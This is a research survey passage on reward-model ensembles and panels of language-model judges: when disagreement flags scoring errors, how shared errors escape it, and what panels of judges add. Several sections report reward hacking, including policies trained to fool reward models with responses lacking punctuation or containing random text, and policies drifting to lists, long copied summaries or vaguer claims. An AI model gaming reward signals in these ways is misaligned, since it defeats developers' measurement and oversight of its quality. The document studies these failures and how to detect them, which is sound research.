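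A single model's uncertainty can also help detect wrong scores. Xu and colleagues trained one pairwise model on about 6,800 comparisons and measured its uncertainty on each new pair by estimating how far the pair lay from the training data. Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose, both on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test set with misleading differences in style. They then sent the most uncertain 44% of RM-Bench pairs to a stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, which raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 77.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from the stronger judge, and selecting pairs by uncertainty added 4.8 points.

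### Responses trained to provoke disagreement

The figures so far come from responses that nobody had optimised against the scorers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared ordinary responses with adversarial ones from a policy trained to fool a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, then trains a more robust reward model on the adversarial responses.

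Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer to label preference data, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on it with different random seeds. They measured disagreement as the gap between the two models' standardised scores. The gap's correlation with the gold score was −0.05 on responses from the initial policy and −0.70 on the adversarial responses. They conclude that disagreement is a useful sign of low quality when it is high, but nearly useless when it is low.

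The gold score measures quality, not error, so the figure of −0.05 does not show that disagreement fails to detect errors. Suppose each reward model's score is the true quality plus its own error. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the quality, so the gap depends only on the two errors. The gap could therefore be an excellent guide to error and still have no correlation with quality. For example, it is small both when the models correctly rate a bad response as bad and when they correctly rate a good one as good. The result does count against subtracting the gap from the reward for every response, which would mostly add noise.

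The figure of −0.70 follows in large part from how the responses came about. The adversarial policy received the reward

R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ is above the initial policy's average for the prompt

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the other one, and λ is usually greater than 1. The policy thus learned to write responses that the first model rated above average and the second rated as low as possible. Bukharin and colleagues also kept only responses with an unusually large gap for their adversarial data set.

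They report that R₁ was similar for the ordinary and the adversarial responses. If R₁ hardly varies, the gap grows only when R₂ falls, and the correlation between the gap and the gold score is the correlation between R₂ and the gold score with its sign reversed. The second reward model was trained on the gold scorer's labels, so the two should agree fairly well. The correlation of −0.70 may reflect little more than the second model still scoring these responses reasonably accurately.

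On the test prompts, every attack scored above average on the first reward model, while its gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The second model's low scores were therefore correct, although the policy could have found good responses that the second model underrated. Large commercial and open reward models had similar weaknesses. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of them, using a separately built reward model as the second scorer, and more than 80% of the attacks succeeded. Some of the successful responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. When one scorer rates a response high and another rates it very low, the low score is usually more accurate, at least for responses found by this kind of search.

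Ordinary overoptimisation seldom produced such extreme failures. As a baseline, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the first reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. By the same strict standard, this policy fooled the reward model on only 1.3% of test prompts. The correlation of −0.70 therefore describes responses that a normal training run rarely generates. The milder failures that it does generate may look more like the ordinary responses.

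Formenti and colleagues also trained two policies on disagreement alone, not on high scores. One policy wrote a response meant to keep disagreement low, and the other read it and wrote an alternative meant to make disagreement as high as possible. On new prompts, training raised average disagreement, measured as variance, from 0.0051 to 0.0139, but the share of comparisons on which the ensemble's preference was wrong fell from 34.3% to 19.4%.

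This may be because the untrained policies often wrote two answers of similar quality, which are hard to rank. Among the errors with high disagreement, the oracle clearly preferred one answer (choosing it in more than 80% of repeated queries) in about 59% of cases before training and 73% after. Whatever the cause, a rise in average disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more scores are wrong.

In the same experiment, a fixed alarm threshold caught a larger share of errors after training, but each alarm was less likely to be right. Formenti and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of the untrained pair's comparisons exceeded it, and roughly 44% of those were errors. After training, 34% of comparisons exceeded it, and only 30% of those were errors. The share of all errors caught rose from about an eighth to about half. A policy trained on reward could change these figures differently, so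 a developer who sets a threshold on the initial policy's outputs needs to check it again with fresh labels as training proceeds.

### A comparison from robotics

Ensemble disagreement also serves as a warning signal for world models, which predict how a physical scene will change after an action. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested whether disagreement predicts a world model's mistakes. Their study concerns predicted dynamics, not scores, so its numbers don't apply to reward models, but it separates several conditions that reward-model studies tend to mix.

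Khan and Šiljak used a simulation in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and compared the disagreement among three predictors with the error in the block's predicted position. All three predictors worked from the output of one frozen image encoder. For predictions one step ahead, in conditions like those in training, disagreement flagged the worst quarter with an AUROC of 0.80. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.56, above the 0.36 that Gleave and Irving found for reward models.

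Disagreement became a weaker signal of error when the predictors had to build on their own predictions, as they do when a robot plans ahead. By the fifteenth step, the rank correlation had fallen to 0.22 and the AUROC to 0.62. Pooling all the steps would have hidden this, because both disagreement and error grow with the number of steps. In the pooled data, the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. Reward-model disagreement needs the same check, because it rises during training along with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. An ensemble is worth using only if it predicts failure better than that KL divergence does.

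Disagreement was worst at detecting errors when the physics changed. On a slippery floor, the position error rose to 2.8 times its normal level, but disagreement fell by 23%. An alarm that went off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on how the block moves, raised disagreement by 13%.

Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to motion information that the three predictors weren't using. A slippery floor shows only in how the block moves from one frame to the next, and removing that motion from the input hardly worsened the predictions. None of the predictors could respond to the slippery floor, so it didn't make them disagree. Khan and Šiljak think a more diverse ensemble wouldn't help unless its members used the missing information. Reward-model heads on one frozen backbone have the same limitation, because none of them can use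 information missing from the backbone's output.

### False alarms and lead time

A developer watching a training run wants to know how often an alarm is false and how early it comes. Lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and when true quality starts to fall. Measuring both the false-alarm rate and the lead time for an ensemble would require many gold-scorer runs, including some in which quality never falls, and an alarm threshold fixed in advance.

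Few results of this kind have been published, and none seem to report how far in advance scorer disagreement warns of failure. Formenti and colleagues measured errors on individual comparisons, not when overoptimisation began in a run, and *RewardUQ* did not include policy training. Most other figures on reward-model failure come from detectors that don't use disagreement.

Some of these detectors read the response itself. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests how well language models detect signs of reward hacking. The best three reached an AUROC of 0.96, while GPT-5 Nano, the weakest, reached 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless responses. These AUROCs are well above those for disagreement, but the tasks differ, and blatant cheating is easier to recognise than a subtle error in ranking two reasonable answers. The benchmark also draws on several sources, so a detector can score higher by telling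 the sources apart.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses distance from the initial policy's responses, rather than disagreement, to detect reward hacking. Its reward model compresses each response into a representation meant to keep only what matters for preference. In this representation, responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking lay much farther from the initial policy's responses than normal ones did. The pattern held for four language models and fifteen data sets, but it did not appear in standard reward models, so a developer would have to train this kind of reward model to use the method.

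*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measured a monitor's lead time on a related problem, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model behave badly in general. The study counted a run as dangerous once the measured rate of misaligned behaviour passed 6%, and the alarm went off once the predicted rate did. The monitor was accurate but gave almost no advance warning. Across 24 runs in which both rates passed 6%, the alarm came early in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and late in four, with a mean lead of 0.4 training steps. The false-positive rate was 2.0%, and all five false positives came from runs that later became dangerous.

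Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, report the best figures for overoptimisation itself. Their rule, which stops a run after two consecutive drops in an outside evaluation score, caught 99% of the overoptimised runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on the training loss levelling off caught 38% and wrongly stopped 25%. However, these results come from a simulator in which an overoptimised run was by definition one whose evaluation score peaks and then declines, the same pattern the rule is designed to detect.

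The rule also needs an outside measure of quality, which disagreement is supposed to replace, and it can act only after quality has begun to fall. It saved 24% of the planned computation with an evaluation after every 5% of training, but less than 1% with one after every 30%.

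## Which scoring errors leave an ensemble in agreement?

Afrin and Shihab split each score into parts to show why disagreement misses the errors that all scorers share. They use this decomposition to derive the fraction of an ensemble's error that disagreement can reveal and to bound how much a search for high scores can exploit the rest.

### Shared and separate errors

Once the scores are on a common scale, scorer j's score for response a to prompt x is

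rⱼ(x, a) = q(x, a) + bⱼ(x) + eⱼ(x, a)

Here q is the response's true quality, bⱼ is scorer j's offset for the prompt, and eⱼ is its error on this response. The errors average zero over the policy's responses to the prompt because the offset absorbs any constant part. Only the errors can change which response scores highest, since the offset is the same for every response.

Suppose the ensemble has J scorers, each with error variance σ², and the average correlation between two scorers' errors is ρ. The ensemble's score is the mean of the individual scores, so its error is the mean of the individual errors, ē. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives

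Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Disagreement D is the average squared deviation of the scores from their mean. True quality is the same in every score, so it cancels, and so do the offsets if all scorers have the same one. What remains is the average squared error minus the square of the mean error. The first has an expected value of σ² and the second of Var(ē), so

E[D] = σ² − Var(ē) = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

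Error variance that doesn't show up as disagreement therefore remains in the ensemble's score. The numbers below assume four scorers and an error variance of 1.

| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.1 |

As the scorers' errors become more alike, the ensemble gets less accurate but appears more certain. The mean of J scorers whose errors have correlation ρ has the same error variance as the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent scorers, which is called the effective number of scorers. When ρ is positive, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many scorers the developer adds. At a correlation of 0.5, four scorers are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98.

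Low disagreement can also mean that the scorers are accurate. Four scorers with independent errors, each with an error variance of 0.1, have an expected disagreement of 0.075, the same as in the last row of the table, but the error variance of their mean is 0.025 instead of 0.925. High disagreement is ambiguous too, because independent errors increase disagreement but largely cancel when the scores are averaged.

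Real ensembles seem to be closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Afrin and Shihab combined four public reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, and estimated an effective number of about 1.5. They had no true quality scores, so they compared the models with a Llama-based reward model from outside the ensemble, and the estimate depends on that choice.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

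Afrin and Shihab prove in three steps that neither the standard deviation nor any more sophisticated statistic can recover the shared error from the scores.

1. Choose any amount h(x, a) that varies between responses and averages zero for each prompt.
2. Add h to the true quality of each response, and subtract h from every scorer's error on it.
3. Add up quality, offset and error again. The two changes cancel, so every score is exactly what it was.

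The mean, the rankings, the disagreement and the correlations between scores depend only on the scores, so they stay the same. But the ensemble's error has changed by h on every response. If four scorers give a response 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, its quality may be 2 and their errors tiny, or its quality may be 0 and all four overrate it by about 2. Adding scorers or responses would not show which is true, because the same three steps would work on the larger data set.

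A developer therefore needs either an assumption about the errors or an anchor, a source of quality information from outside the ensemble. Subtracting the anchor's score from each scorer's score gives an estimate of that scorer's error, but if the anchor is imperfect, its error enters every estimate equally and looks like an error that the scorers share. In a simulation where the mean's error had a true variance of 0.625, Afrin and Shihab added anchor noise with a variance of 0.5, and the estimated variance rose to 1.12 while disagreement did not change. Such noise would make the effective number of 1.5 too low. If the Llama reward model instead shares errors with the ensemble, those errors cancel in the subtraction and the figure is too high.

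Two anchors can remove the noise if their errors are independent of each other and of the scorers' errors. The developer estimates the scorers' errors once with each anchor and takes the covariance between the two sets of estimates, in which the anchors' errors average out. This brought the simulated estimate back to 0.62. Independent errors are much harder to obtain in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two good measures of quality would not be negatively correlated, so at least one of the models was a poor anchor for open-ended prompts.

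Logical contradictions can sometimes reveal shared errors even when the correct answers are unknown. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of language models judge complementary claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", of which exactly one is true. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, this is enough to prove a shared error rate of at least 6%.

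In the other four pairs, both models may accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their verdicts are then consistent and look the same as those of two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts cannot determine how often this happens. In their experiments with 15 open-weight models, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the data set, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. It catches least when the models rarely contradict themselves, which is also when a developer would be most inclined to trust them. Using the check on reward models would require pairs of responses in which exactly one is correct, which are easier to construct for factual claims than for essays.

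### What a search can exploit

A shared error matters more once something searches for high scores. Best-of-K sampling, which is best-of-n with K candidates, favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Leaving the prompt offset aside, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most the largest mean error among the K candidates. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected size of that largest error:

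E[max ē] ≤ √(2v log K)

Here v describes the spread of the ensemble's mean error, and for normally distributed errors it is the variance in the table above. The derivation assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, E[exp(λē)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every number λ. If λ is positive, exp(λ max ē) is one of the K values exp(λē), so it cannot exceed their sum, and the expected value of the sum is at most K exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

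E[max ē] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K/v), where it equals the bound. A similar argument shows that expected regret is at most twice the bound, where regret is how much worse the selected response is than the best of the K candidates.

For the four scorers in the table and 32 candidates, the bound is 1.3 with independent errors, 2.1 at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.5 at 0.9. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises the bound by only 41%, while going from a correlation of 0 to 0.9 raises it by 92%. At these sizes, using scorers with less correlated errors therefore limits the damage more than searching fewer candidates does.

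Afrin and Shihab simulated normally distributed errors for 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average regret never exceeded 12% of its bound. These simulations check the algebra, but they can't show that real scorers meet the assumptions, and there are two reasons to doubt that they do.

First, an ensemble may share a rare but severe flaw. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes every member overrate it by 10 points, and the scores are otherwise perfect. The error variance is only 0.1, so the formula gives a bound of 1.2 points for 1,000 candidates. But a search over 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding the phrase and being wrong by 10 points. The bound fails because such errors aren't sub-Gaussian with v = 0.1.

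Training also changes the responses. The bound still holds when a search chooses new candidates based on earlier scores, as long as the errors on each new candidate still average zero and stay sub-Gaussian given everything seen so far. A policy that has learned to exploit a flaw breaks this condition because it produces responses on which the average error is positive, so Afrin and Shihab don't extend the guarantee to unrestricted policy training. The bound applies to best-of-K with a fixed policy, where overoptimisation is usually milder.

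Their measurements on real reward models changed in the direction the theory predicts. With 32 candidates from a small language model, the overstatement fell from 1.19 for one reward model to 0.80 for the ensemble of four, while regret fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. That comparison used a single ensemble, so part of the change may depend on which models were added. A second experiment tested every subset of five reward models on math problems with known answers. The mean of all five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). The generator solved only about 3% of the problems, so the result may not hold for stronger generators.

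Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the theory into a certificate, a guaranteed limit on the error computed from real data. They took 80 prompts with two responses each and used the differences between the two responses, which removes the prompt offsets. From these differences they estimated the variance of the ensemble's error, with exact answer checking as one anchor and a reward model as the other. A guarantee has to allow for an unlucky sample, so they added a correction to the estimate. With m pairs and their settings, the correction is

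4√(log 40/(2m))

For 80 pairs, the correction was 0.61 and the median variance estimate was 0.017, so the correction was about 36 times as large as the estimate it was correcting. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, averaging rule and search size, the certified limit was no lower than the largest error the scale allows, so the certificate was valid but uninformative. Shrinking the correction to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

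Even that many pairs would probably not be enough. The certificate replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with only the range of the scores, which adds a second term that doesn't depend on the variance. With 32 candidates, this term alone is 4.8, on a scale where no error can exceed 2. A tighter formula in the paper gives about 2.9 at the median variance, which is still above 2. A useful guarantee would need both more data and stronger knowledge of how rare large errors are.

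### Reward hacks that every scorer rewards

Trained policies show errors similar to the shared errors in these formulas. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against single reward models and against the average of their most diverse ensemble, whose members came from separate pretraining runs. They compared the policies' outputs with the preference data and identified five recurring patterns that the ensemble had not prevented.

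The assistant policy learned to answer with lists, although the annotators had shown no preference for them. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected responses. After training, about half of the answers were lists, both for the policy trained on the ensemble and for policies trained on three of its members.

The policy that summarised Reddit posts doubled the length of its summaries, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post also doubled. Here the preference data did favour both changes, since preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and training made this slight preference dominant.

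The news summariser, which the researchers rewarded for staying faithful to the article, instead produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances of error. This happened with every reward model in the ensemble. Ensembles also improved results least on this task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models had learned the same simple strategy of rewarding short outputs.

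They attribute the failures to how ensembles extrapolate. Members tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training change the verdict. Far from the training data, they can all extend the same trend. Suppose three reward models have learned to give 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each extra sentence, from data in which responses differed by a sentence or two. For ten extra sentences they give 9, 10 and 11 points. Their standard deviation grows tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.8, which a monitor might notice. But their mean also grows tenfold, so a developer would have to subtract more than 12 standard deviations to cancel the reward for length.

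Shared errors also occur among models from different developers, and they tend to have identifiable causes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four language models from different families was unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, but on none of 530 mathematics problems. The study set aside two of the six cases and traced the other four to a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had adopted. In a question about enthalpy of formation, for example, all four models made the same modelling assumption and reached the same wrong number, whereas arithmetic errors would have led them to different numbers.

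### Measuring distance from familiar data

If scorers go wrong together when they extrapolate, a developer could measure how unfamiliar a response is instead of how much the scorers disagree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend work on such methods, and note that Monte Carlo dropout has the same weakness as ensembles because it doesn't account for distance from the training data. The proof above doesn't rule this approach out, since distance depends on the response itself and not only on its scores. However, the approach assumes that unfamiliar responses are the ones scorers overrate.

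*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies the idea to best-of-n with a single reward model. It adapts a reinforcement learning technique in which an agent explores by seeking out situations that a small network predicts badly, but penalises those situations instead.

1. Freeze the reward model and take the list of numbers that it computes for a response at an intermediate layer, T(x, y).
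2. Train a second network, P, to predict those numbers on ordinary responses from the policy. This needs prompts but no preference labels.
3. For a new response, compute the squared prediction error ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖². It should be small for familiar responses and large for unusual ones.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score, and select the response with the highest result.

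Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on responses to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy with 512 candidates, where overoptimisation was worst.

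| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 candidates by 9.6 points and removed most of the decline. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best, so the reward model's score had become harmful there.

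Part of the gain probably comes from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and Yu and colleagues show a long, incorrect response without the required ending that the reward model ranked first of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th. They also acknowledge that on easy problems the penalty helps by filtering out badly formatted answers. Many BigBench-Hard tasks are multiple choice, so guessing should give an accuracy above 1.7%, which also suggests that answers were in the wrong form. A penalty that detects missing formatting is useful, but it may do less against a well-formatted answer with a subtle mistake.

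Accuracy depends heavily on which features the predictor has to match. When it had to match a random network instead of the reward model's own layer, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but their accuracy at 512 candidates was lower, at 78 to 80% compared with 81 to 82%. A predictor that is too capable also predicts unusual responses well, so its error doesn't distinguish them from ordinary ones.

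Distance can also serve as a penalty during reinforcement learning. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a response lies from the initial policy's average response, allowing for correlations between features. The paper combines this penalty with a compressed reward model. With Llama 2 as the policy, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers on 51% of helpfulness prompts, and those of a policy trained on an ensemble's average score on 14%. Without the penalty, the compressed reward model still won by 49% to 15%, so most of the advantage over the ensemble came from the different reward model. In a direct comparison, the policy trained with the penalty beat the one trained without it by 28% to 24% on helpfulness and 39% to 16% on harmlessness, with ties making up the rest.

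Distance is a less dependable sign of error when nobody has optimised the outputs. Gorbett and colleagues ranked claims that two models both accepted by the Mahalanobis distance of the models' internal activations from the average. With one type of classifier reading the activations, this ranking picked out false claims with an AUROC of 0.89 on simple factual statements but 0.50, which is chance, on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The classifiers' confidence did better on average, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.63 for distance. False claims in an ordinary data set needn't look unusual, but a policy being optimised for reward often has to produce unusual outputs to gain more of it.

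Some of the reward hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues found would also be hard to detect by their distance from the training data. A summary twice the normal length may well lie outside that data, but a list does not, since about one in twelve responses in the preference data was a list. Only the frequency of lists is unusual, at half of all answers. Detecting that requires comparing the distribution of outputs with the training data, for instance by tracking the share of lists over time.

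No distance measure can detect errors that come from the labels. If annotators consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, every scorer would learn to do the same, even on familiar responses. Yu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for their method excludes this case because it assumes that the reward model is exactly right about familiar features and that true quality doesn't depend on unfamiliar ones. The second assumption also rules out unfamiliar features that make a response better. The method would therefore give the same penalty to a policy that found a better way to solve a problem as to one that found a flaw in the scorer, and only an outside check on the answer could distinguish them.

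## What does agreement among language-model judges show?

When judges from several companies agree on a verdict, it is more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on whether the judges tend to make different mistakes. Language models often make the same ones, and in the best-known test a panel of nine was worth only about two independent judges.

### Why developers use panels

A single judge has biases, including a well-known preference for its own outputs. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second on a benchmark where human votes put it fourth. They proposed replacing the large judge with a panel of three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, at about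 a seventh of the cost.

The panel's lead over its best member was much smaller. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.763 against the best member's 0.749 on one set and 0.906 against 0.902 on another. On the third, Haiku alone scored slightly higher than the panel.

The usual argument for expecting more is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose independently between a right and a wrong answer, and each is right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2. The majority's accuracy then rises with every two voters added and approaches 100%. Two new voters can change the result only if the current majority leads by one vote. In that case, they correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever p is above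 1/2. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of nine 98.0%.

The jury theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are hard to satisfy together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. Judges who read the same misleading answer have a common cause of error, so their votes aren't independent. If we consider only answers that mislead in the same way, the votes may be independent, but each judge may be wrong about those answers more often than right, which would violate the competence premise.

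Suppose a tenth of answers are misleading, and each judge is right 70% of the time on ordinary answers but 30% of the time on misleading ones. One judge is right 66% of the time overall, and a majority vote of nine is right 82% of the time. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 90% but never passes it, because a large panel gets almost every misleading answer wrong. On those answers, going from one judge to nine lowers accuracy from 30% to 10%.

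### Raw agreement, kappa and error correlation

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high by chance when most verdicts are the same. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. Suppose two judges mark 100 answers as pass or fail and agree on 84. If each judge passes 50 answers, pₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.68. If each passes 90, pₑ is 0.82 and κ is 0.11. For ordered grades, a weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

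Neither statistic shows whether the shared verdicts are right. Suppose human labels reveal that each judge was wrong on 20 of the 100 answers and that both were wrong on 12. Independent errors would have coincided on only 4. The error correlation is

φ = (0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

In 12 of the 84 cases where the judges agreed, both were wrong. A second judge adds less when its errors correlate with the first's, and a developer can't compute that correlation without labels.

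### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine judges were. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three data sets with 100 human labels per item, and counted the most common human label as correct.

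On the main data set, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31) by the formula for the effective number of scorers. Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, as they do when they supply preference data.

| Data set | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Predicted for independent judges |
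|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was never meaningfully better than its best member, and it was clearly worse on three of the four data sets. But a developer needs labels to know which judge is best. On MNLI, a judge picked at random would be right 67.5% of the time on average, 4.5 points below the panel.

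The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error pattern but votes independently of the others. For the inference tasks, Kohli estimated the error patterns separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Allowing for difficulty in this way explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. Items that are easy for people but hard for every model would still count towards the unexplained part, and they should, because a panel cannot correct the errors on them.

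All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right in more than 99.9% of their unanimous verdicts. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, so unanimity is informative. Sending every split verdict to human annotators would catch about 90% of the panel's errors, but the annotators would have to check 68% of the items, including 60% of those the panel got right.

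Some of the errors are debatable. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and an average of 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer on the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong. However, the effective number rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. All four tasks also ask for a choice from two or three fixed labels, so the correlation could differ for essays or code reviews graded on a scale.

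Nothing Kohli tried made the judges much more independent. New wording, a different order of labels and random sampling left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93, because the most accurate judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Other ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, reduced accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%.

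Adding many more judges doesn't help either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on the same three inference tasks and again found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The panel did somewhat better at estimating how human opinion divides over an item, where it was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels.

Changing the panel's members helped more. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate judges with ones ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25 to 56%, because the strongest judges had largely duplicated one another. Li and colleagues used human labels to find these replacements, so a developer would need some human labels to do the same.

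### Repeated votes and artificial agreement

A panel can also consist of one judge asked the same question several times. Yang, Hou and Yang audited such panels in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), using LLMBar, a set of response pairs designed to mislead judges. The errors of repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. With the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

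Predictions of the juries' accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 points when they assumed independent votes, and by 0.8 when they used the measured error correlation. Juries that mixed model families were also less accurate than the independence assumption predicted. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a jury's error correlation along with its size.

The audit also found that judges can agree for reasons unrelated to quality. Swapping the order of two responses changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and 14.7% of the verdicts from MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge. Two judges that both favour the first position will tend to agree on close pairs whichever response comes first. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards the first response on RewardBench, despite instructions to avoid this.

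Software can also create false agreement. In the audit's debate experiment, the program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first response and did not log these cases. Two judges whose outputs both failed to parse would have appeared to agree.

### The same mistakes across many models

Shared errors occur across many language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

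Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options would tempt any reader, and an error in the answer key would make two correct models look wrong together. But the pattern across models is harder to dismiss. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after accounting for a shared company. Better judges may therefore make fewer errors but be less useful as checks on one another.

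Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the model under test on 60, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 answers as correct, 4 more than it should. If they had matched on only 5, the judge's errors would have cancelled out and the score would have been the true 60.

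In the real data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge's scores can therefore be too high for a weak policy and too low for one that has become more accurate than the judge. A judge that reads full responses against a rubric might behave differently from one that only compares final answers.

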